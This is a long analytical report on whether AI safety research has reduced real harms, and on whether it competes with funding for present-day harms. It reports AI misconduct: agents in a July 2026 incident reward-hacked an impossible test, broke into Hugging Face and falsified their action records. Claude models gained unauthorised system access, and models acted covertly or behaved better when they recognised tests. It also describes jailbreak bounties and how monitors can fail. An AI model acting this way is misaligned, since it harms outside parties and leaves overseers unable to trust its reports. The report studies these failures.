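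| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, even if its score correlates highly with capability. But it would probably have improved without any safety research, so the researchers' counterfactual effect could be close to zero. A funder can partly avoid this problem by comparing the same model with and without a remedy.

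The models in that study are now long out of date, but the problem remains. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. It found that several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, agreed more closely with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, behaved more like a reasoning score. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

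Researchers have also built many benchmarks for agents since 2024, but these have problems too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them. In one, models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the best of 18 at avoiding harmful tasks on one benchmark and the worst at recognising harmless behaviour on another. The benchmarks test different things, so the conflicting rankings do not prove that any of them is bad. But if applicants for funding could choose the benchmark, they could often pick one that gave the result they wanted.

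### What outsiders can show

Outsiders can test a chatbot by talking to it. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as three 13-year-olds and collected 1,200 responses from ChatGPT on self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. Education Week (2025) reported that more than half were harmful. When failures are this common, about 50 independent responses from each of two versions would be enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, by the formula above. But the 1,200 responses came from only 60 scripted prompts, so they were far from independent.

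*SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and the testing company Vals AI, tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. When the simulated teenager objected to an answer, failure rates involving diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in over 80 per cent of the chatbots that had not been told to expect teenagers. Tests like this can show whether a new version of a chatbot handles the same situations better, but not how often real teenagers get into those situations or what happens to them afterwards.

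Researchers who can run their own service, as Bastani and colleagues did, are best placed to demonstrate a reduction in harm without an AI company's cooperation. Others could work with an organisation that uses AI, such as a hospital or a police force, if it agreed to share its records and try a remedy. Both groups would do best with a harm that is common and appears quickly. Someone with a remedy for a rare harm in ChatGPT would need OpenAI to install it and count the results, and a mathematician would first need somebody to turn a theorem into a remedy. A strict results requirement would therefore let AI companies decide whether many outside researchers, including their critics, could qualify for philanthropic money.

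## What AI safety research has done for systems in use

AI companies control most of the systems on which a strict funder would want to see results. They have built into those systems several methods that safety researchers developed with future AI in mind. The most lenient version of the results requirement needs only one success anywhere, so the field already meets it if any of these methods has reduced an existing harm. Companies have published many test scores for the methods and a few figures from real use, but very little about how the methods affected people.

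### Training on human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down. They were concerned about a mismatch between what people want and what a capable system would pursue if its designers gave it a crude written goal. Their method has three steps:

1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
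2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices.
3. The system practises whatever earns a high score, while people keep comparing new clips.

The reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of someone's time.

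OpenAI then applied the method to text. By 2020, people preferred its model's summaries of online posts to those the posts' writers had supplied. OpenAI also trained a version of its GPT-3 model, called InstructGPT, on the preferences of about 40 contractors. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT the default for customers who built products on its models. In November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

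The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to ordinary GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. When asked to work from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of social bias. Greater general ability explains the gains on many safety scores, but not these gains, because OpenAI compared models with and without the new training. However, these results come from judging the answers, and nobody tracked what happened to the people who received them.

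Preference training can also cause harm, because people sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's best evidence of improvement is its later estimate that bad answers about suicide had become 65 per cent less common in real conversations, which a lenient funder might accept as a reduction in harm.

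### Training on written principles

Contractors can't compare millions of answers, and they may be unable to judge a system that knows more than they do. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, a way to get more out of a small amount of human guidance. They gave a model a short list of principles, had it criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and trained it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harm in the preference method.

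The researchers wanted AI to help supervise other AI, including systems that match or exceed people's abilities. Crowdworkers who compared the models' answers found the new model less harmful and less evasive than one trained on human judgements of harm. Anthropic has used the method in its Claude models since their first release in 2023. The published evidence again concerns answers in tests.

In a related method from OpenAI, a model learns the text of the company's safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, used the method to make models less likely to work secretly against their users, a danger that had long been hypothetical. In test scenarios, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The researchers warned that the trained model also recognised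 tests more often, and they found that recognising a test made it behave better, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is another reason for caution. In July the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during security evaluations. The models' cyber safeguards had been deliberately switched off, and a mistake in an outside company's set-up had left the models connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security and two alignment problems, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Years of training on written principles had not removed either problem.

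### Filters for dangerous requests

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describe them in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A filter is a separate model that reads requests and answers and stops anything that looks dangerous. They were preparing for a later danger, and expected the work to reduce the risk from such weapons considerably "once these risks become substantial".

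The researchers wrote rules that allowed, for example, explanations of household chemicals but blocked help with acquiring restricted ones. A model without safety training then wrote examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers, and the researchers trained the filters on these. The filter for answers updates its score with every word or part of a word, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

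They tested two versions. For the first, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets around a model's safeguards on nearly all questions about a subject. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but this version refused far too many harmless requests. The second, more practical version refused over 95 per cent of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent without filters. It raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

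Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed two kinds of attack that could get past the earlier filters. They replaced the separate filters with one that judges each answer together with the request. To save money, they later added a cheap filter that passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

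| Filter system | High-risk attacks found | Queries by testers | Attacks per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter, then an expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

These rates are based on very few attacks. If the first two systems were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, the second would still look at least this good by luck about a quarter of the time. Another reason to favor the newer design is that a disguised answer is easier to spot next to the request that produced it.

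Cunningham and colleagues then built a final system with a stronger second stage and a first stage that needed far less computation. They ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged one in 2,000 exchanges. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a trick that reliably drew highly detailed answers to all the questions. Experts working outside the prize programme had found such tricks for the previous version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

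None of this shows that fewer people came to harm. The researchers do not know how many of the people the filters blocked would have tried to make a weapon, and the number who would have succeeded is probably close to zero so far. There is therefore no baseline against which to show a reduction in harm. A funder who required such a reduction would give these filters no credit, although they may be among the field's most valuable products if the danger grows.

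Computer crime is a better place to look for results, because criminals already use AI for it. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers it suspected of working for a state had used Claude to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool for finding such users. After each answer, the system asks Claude whether the conversation might be harmful and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation.

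At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the tool flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most urgent. Both percentages measure agreement with another AI system, which can itself be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the tool has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Finding this misuse may well have prevented some crimes, and it is close to what a strict funder wants. But the company does not estimate how many people the tool saved from harm, and an attacker who loses access to Claude can move to a model with weaker safeguards.

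### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on why this matters in the long run that he hoped people would understand AI systems before the systems "reach an overwhelming level of power". The best-documented use so far is more modest, making filters cheaper.

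As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that an answer is harmful. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. Because the model computes the activations anyway, running the probe takes almost no extra computation. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes in 2016 as foundational research into what the layers of a neural network represent, rather than as a way to filter harmful answers.

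Cunningham and colleagues used a probe in the first stage of their final system, and a second probe combined with an ordinary filter in the next stage. Filtering took less than a fortieth of the computation that their single large filter had needed. They averaged each probe's scores over a run of neighbouring words, because otherwise one odd word could get a harmless answer flagged. Google has also added probes to Gemini, its main family of models, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

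Probes have clear limits. The system described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) covers a single fixed policy on one model. Another AI model labeled its training data, and the researchers excluded unlabeled passages from both training and testing. They do not yet know whether the approach works on other deployed systems or against a model that deliberately tries to avoid detection.

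A second kind of tool turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other rebuilds the activations from that description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the words must have carried much of the information. Anthropic's researchers used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it recognized it was being tested, although it had not written this. A good test result means less if the model knew it was a test. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so auditors have to check the tool's findings by other means.

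*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and no published figure shows how much harm they prevent.

Lindsey reports that the team used to work towards a full account of how neural networks operate, which has proved difficult. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and Smith, 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment.

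Sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting a model's activations into understandable parts, were one disappointment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report by a DeepMind team that got negative results on practical tasks and then gave the technique a lower priority. In one task, detecting harmful requests, the technique did no better than simple probes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the team's leader, Neel Nanda, offers a more encouraging example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the activations linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

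These changes give some support to critics who think research needs feedback, since two leading teams reached a similar conclusion without a funder forcing them to. The teams now test their work on problems in current models, such as hidden reasoning, but neither waits for proof that an existing harm has fallen. Their new tools also build on years of research that could not have provided such proof.

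Interpretability can also expose remedies that only look successful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about computer attacks. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A funder who relied on the models' lower scores would have paid for a reduction in danger that probably had not happened.

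### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, found a way to cooperate and broke into Hugging Face. Safety researchers had warned about this general kind of misbehaviour for years. In 2016, several of them published a list of research problems that included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

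METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the outside investigation with a researcher from Redwood and found something very similar. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to pass anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

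Reward hacking by capable agents is therefore an existing harm, in that it has damaged someone. A break-in at another company should count even if the system responsible was not in use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype not intended for release. The incident does not establish larger fears, such as that agents will seek lasting power over people. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

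One long-predicted danger has occurred in a limited form, while human extinction remains speculative. A funder with a fixed list of existing harms would need to revise it each time a predicted danger occurred.

The incident adds little to the field's record of success. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and its existing safeguards failed. OpenAI now uses a system that monitors the reasoning agents write down as they work. The system was not running at the time, but the company believes it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to a claim quoted in Henry's blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026).

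If OpenAI is right, a remedy already existed and the company had not switched it on. A results requirement would then punish researchers for someone else's decision. But the company has an obvious interest in believing that its new system works, and the outsiders did not check, since Greenblatt notes that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their agreed scope. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which gives some reason for doubt. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. These were easy to notice, but METR could not rule out ones that were harder to notice, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

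Henry searched both reports and found no mention of interpretability. METR's investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators had to rely mostly on messages and written reasoning, the same kinds of records that the agents had been trying to alter.

### What the published research studies

The methods that reached products come from a few teams, mostly inside companies, so they are a poor guide to the typical safety paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the wider literature in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases for papers about AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, excluding papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need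 for safe AI.

The researchers sorted the papers by type of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that makes mistakes when pictures are blurred or some training labels are wrong. The next largest concerned the difficulty of monitoring AI systems. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", contained the work closest to popular ideas of AI risk, including systems that rewrite their own code, resist correction or threaten human survival. The papers most often presented an algorithm that had been tested on data. About 10 per cent offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without any experiment.

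Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that people are wrong to equate it with existential risk. On this view, a strict rule for the whole field looks unnecessary, since most of the work already deals with faults in current systems. But the critics have a narrower group in mind, which the review largely leaves out because it excluded most work that had not passed peer review, including the online forums where many alignment researchers publish. The search also ended on November 1, 2023, before most of the recent growth in funding.

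The word "robust" also brings in much general machine learning research. A classifier that copes with blurred pictures may prevent accidents in a self-driving car or help a shop sort photographs of shoes. The review covers what researchers studied and how, not whether anyone was safer as a result. Papers about present-day faults can lack that evidence, just as papers about future ones can. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found relatively little research that tested robots and other physical systems in the real world.

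### A theory without a product

The off-switch game is an example of theoretical work that has not yet led to anything practical. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley published it around the same time as the paper on human preferences. They asked why a capable machine would let anyone switch it off, given that it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

A machine that is uncertain about what its user wants does best by leaving the user free to switch it off. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it proposes the action and leaves the user free to switch it off, the user will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6.

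The result depends on the machine's uncertainty and the user's judgement. A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. If the user chooses wrongly a fraction q of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10q. This is less than 2 once q is above 0.4, so a machine that believed the user erred more often than that would ignore the user.

No widely used AI system appears to rely on this theory. Developers use examples and written principles to teach today's language models to accept interruption, and the models do not keep an explicit list of the goals a user might have, with a probability for each. Researchers at Berkeley have since trained an assistant based on related ideas to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, but it is still experimental. MIRI's mathematical work on agents that accept correction has not been used in a product either.

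In 2017, a funder would have struggled to predict that training on human preferences would shape products used by hundreds of millions of people while the off-switch game remained theoretical. Both projects had similar motives, and neither could show any reduction in harm. The best-known evidence for training on human preferences was a simulated backflip, but this was an experiment, so a funder who asked only for some kind of feedback would have chosen the project that succeeded.

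### Whether companies would have done it anyway

Even a method that works might have been developed without safety research. Companies want chatbots that follow instructions, and preference training achieved this so well that contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Computer scientists had trained simple agents on human feedback about a decade earlier. In January 2022 Google described training its chatbot LaMDA on ratings from crowdworkers. If Christiano and his colleagues had studied something else, another team would probably have developed a similar method within a few years.

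Getting a remedy early is still valuable. If a method prevents 500 injuries a year and safety research brings it forward by two years, the research deserves credit for preventing 1,000 injuries, but not for those prevented after that. Nobody has a good estimate of how many injuries preference training prevents each year or how many years earlier it arrived because of safety research.

The objection is weaker for filters that block help with weapons, because they cost money to run, annoy some customers, and mostly protect people who are not customers. Sharma and colleagues did their work to meet commitments in Anthropic's own safety policy. Fear of lawsuits or new laws might have led a company to build something similar, but probably later and with less testing.

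Critics also complain that this research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. ChatGPT, which people would have found much less useful without preference training, reached a million users in five days and set off a race among technology companies. Filters also help companies release stronger models. Sharma and colleagues want safeguards that "enable the wide deployment of LLMs with advanced scientific capabilities". In 2023, Christiano defended his work on preference training partly by arguing that holding the method back would have let capabilities build up unnoticed, leading to a more sudden jump later.

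If companies would soon have found preference training on their own, safety researchers deserve less credit for its benefits, but they also did not speed AI up by much. Critics therefore can't fully press both the objection that the benefits would have come anyway and the objection that the research accelerated AI. Supporters can't take full credit for the benefits and deny any part in the acceleration. The research most likely brought both forward by a year or two, and nobody knows whether the benefits were worth the acceleration.

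Companies funded most of the safety research that reached products, although OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017 and received philanthropic money. The record is therefore better evidence about safety research in general than about the grants that a results requirement would cover.

### Harms the methods miss

These methods apply to language models. They would not have stopped Detroit police from jailing Robert Williams or corrected the Dutch tax authority's treatment of benefit claimants, because those harms came from other kinds of software and from the officials who used it. A model that follows instructions better may even be more useful to an employer or a government that wants to watch people.

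The methods have also harmed some workers. TIME reported in January 2023 that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. Training on written principles needs fewer people to label such material, since a model makes the comparisons. Nobody seems to have measured how much distress this has spared workers.

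Researchers concerned with present harms can also show some results. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' face analysis software and reported in 2018 that it misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had not named had error rates of 22.5 and 31.4 per cent for the same group.

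That comparison is better evidence that research made a difference than any available for preference training, though the two other companies may have differed in other ways. But it measures only the accuracy of software, and Detroit police arrested Williams about two years after the first study came out.

A supporter of long-term research can answer that no field should have to solve every problem, and that cancer researchers do not lose their grants because people still die of malaria. This is a good answer to the demand that all safety research demonstrate a reduction in existing harms before it is funded. It is not much of an answer to someone who wants a larger share of the money to go to research on discrimination and surveillance, because it concedes that long-term research will mostly not solve those problems.

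### Whether success will last

Some of these methods may work less well as models improve. Preference training relies on people recognising a good answer, which is harder when the answer is a long program or an unfamiliar proof. Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such monitoring, which OpenAI expects would have caught the July attack, may therefore already be losing some of its value.

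Other methods could improve along with the models. Zhang and colleagues find that self-assessment gets better as Claude becomes more capable, because the model that answers the user also does the checking. This helps when the user is the threat, but a model that is itself the threat would be reporting on its own misconduct, and a more capable one could also be better at leaving things out of its reports.

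## Experiments and surveys on competition between present and long-term concerns

Many people who object to long-term safety funding believe that it takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Displacement occurs when one problem loses money or attention because another receives it. It is hard to demonstrate because it depends on what the first problem would otherwise have received. Suppose grants for research on algorithmic discrimination rise from $50 million to $60 million in a year when long-term funding doubles. If they would otherwise have reached $70 million, long-term work displaced $10 million, even though the total grew. If they would otherwise have stayed at $50 million, publicity about AI's dangers may have contributed to the increase.

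Nobody can observe the year that did not happen, so researchers have run experiments, followed trends and asked people what they think.

### Headlines about extinction

One worry is that stories about superintelligence are more gripping than stories about biased software. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee from the arts and humanities pointed out that vivid stories make a danger easy to talk about, whether or not it is the greatest one.

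Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about existential risks from AI change what people worry about. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, recruited through a website that pays study participants. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the prose would be similar across subjects.

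Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how significant they would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | In an earlier study of 3,000 people | In the last study, of 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
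| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only real sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. It did not reappear in the last study. Working back from that study's p-value, the true effect on perceived impact could plausibly range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

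Participants who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely.

In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said that talk of distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. A commentary called *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went further and called the distraction claim simply untrue. The experiments do not support that stronger claim, because nobody in them had to give up an article about bias to read one about extinction, whereas an editor with room for one AI story has to choose. Critics are also concerned about years of coverage rather than five headlines, and by 2024 the control group had lived through plenty of that coverage too.

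Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for advocacy groups, so they want messages that move people, but they have no obvious reason to understate how well messages about extinction work.

### Why concern is different from money

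Survey participants can rate every risk nine out of ten because their ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total. But if a foundation with $100 million to spend gives another $10 million to AI control, it has to take that money from something else. This would be the displacement that critics complain about only if the money came from work on discrimination, and it might instead come from malaria nets or from what the foundation was saving for next year.

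The people in the experiments also do not decide where the money goes. A few donors control most philanthropic spending on AI safety, and their grants could stay the same even if millions of readers became less worried about bias. A donor could also move $100 million after a conversation that no survey would detect. Public concern probably matters more for government funding, since ministers want to be re-elected.

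### Grants for present harms

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, a 2018 Future of Life Institute article, AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna described two separate, growing pools of money (Krakovna, 2018). She reasoned that donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk were particularly interested in advanced AI and would probably not have funded work that applied only to current systems, so their grants did not take money from such work. She did see competition for media attention, and said she would be very happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence altogether.

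The publicity of 2023 was a rough test of her argument. If fear of extinction was drawing money away from present harms, organisations that work on those harms should have found it harder to raise funds, but two of the best known did not. In August 2023, five months after the open letter calling for a pause, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years. That was almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant to the League. Ford also gave Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three years. In November, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

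The effect on attention is harder to judge. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after that spring, and President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered discrimination, fraud and privacy. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects linked to catastrophe. ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so the extinction debate may still have drawn some attention away from bias even though interest in bias rose. The August grants may also have been in preparation before the letter appeared.

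Funders have since committed more money to present harms. Ten foundations launched Humanity AI on October 14, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year plan to fund work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. The foundations will make many of the grants through their own programmes, and some of these might have happened without the initiative. Their shared fund is much smaller than $500 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $10 million for a later open call and $8 million for 12 organisations, including $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute.

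Humanity AI's plan averages $100 million a year. Philanthropists expect to spend about 18 times that on AI safety in 2026, after more than tripling their spending in a year. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since Humanity AI also pays for journalism and the arts, and some safety money funds work on current models. But funding for present harms has almost certainly grown more slowly than funding for AI safety. Critics can reasonably object to the gap, but it is not evidence that safety funding has displaced funding for present harms, because none of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI is among the largest funders of AI safety.

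Displacement is more likely where one budget covers both kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation pays for both from a single programme, so a larger grant for one may well mean a smaller grant for the other. The UK AI Security Institute also has to divide a fixed sum. The most worrying example is AI companies, some of which reportedly cut the teams that dealt with present harms while investing heavily in safety. But they may have made those cuts to save money, regardless of their safety spending, and outsiders would need their internal budgets to find out.

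### Competition for researchers

Research funding is only useful if there are people to do the work. In 2018, Krakovna thought that so few people worked on advanced AI safety that other fields were hardly affected by losing them. She also expected long-term safety and present-day concerns to attract different people, with those who cared most about social justice choosing to work on algorithmic bias. AI safety is now a much larger field, so its effect on other fields needs to be checked again.

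*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model to identify 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. Safety research has not displaced ethics research at these conferences, although two of the 12 specialise in ethics and would publish it regardless.

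Researchers also tended to collaborate within their own field. About 83 per cent of collaborations joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, compared with roughly 50 per cent expected if field made no difference. This figure makes the fields look more separate than they are, because about half of researchers with at least two papers had written about both subjects, and it appears to leave them out or assign each of them to one side. Another of Roytburg and Miller's measures shows a smaller gap. A chain of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random.

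Krakovna's claim that the two fields attract different people therefore looks partly right. But fields with separate teams can still compete, for example for students. A student who could have joined either field can write only one thesis, and co-authorship records do not show which field she turned down.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how the safety field recruits students. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and write the papers that the next reading group discusses. Donors paid for much of the field's growth. One was the Future Fund, which spent the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's money in 2022.

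Money could plausibly draw talented people away from research on present harms in this way. However, Ahmed and colleagues deliberately focused on the safety community, so their study cannot show that AI ethics lost anyone. The Future Fund's collapse in November 2022 could have provided a test, because recruiting for ethics research should have become easier once a big competitor disappeared. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which makes the effect of the collapse hard to isolate.

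Displacement also matters less when one project serves both purposes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the division between AI ethics and AI safety as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, but did not measure those resources. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety researchers wrote more about preventing harms from future capabilities. Both groups were concerned about transparency, irreproducible results, and weak governance. Funding for work on making AI systems more transparent could help both groups, so neither should count all of it as a loss.

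### What experts fear

Surveys could show whether experts would want AI safety research funding moved. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and covered 24 risks.

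The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, both if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks and if they took practical, cost-effective ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so it could fall far short of extinction.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures |
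|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Developers racing one another | 16.6% | 7% |

Some of the experts' concerns are both present and long-term. People already use AI in cyberattacks, and critics of the technology industry worry about concentration of power as much as people who fear an AI takeover do. False information, a present harm, also ranked in the top five for average severity. The top five scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little.

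The experts also disagreed about what mattered most. When Saeri and colleagues asked each of them to name three top concerns from 24 risks, only 26.8 per cent named the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Random selection would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

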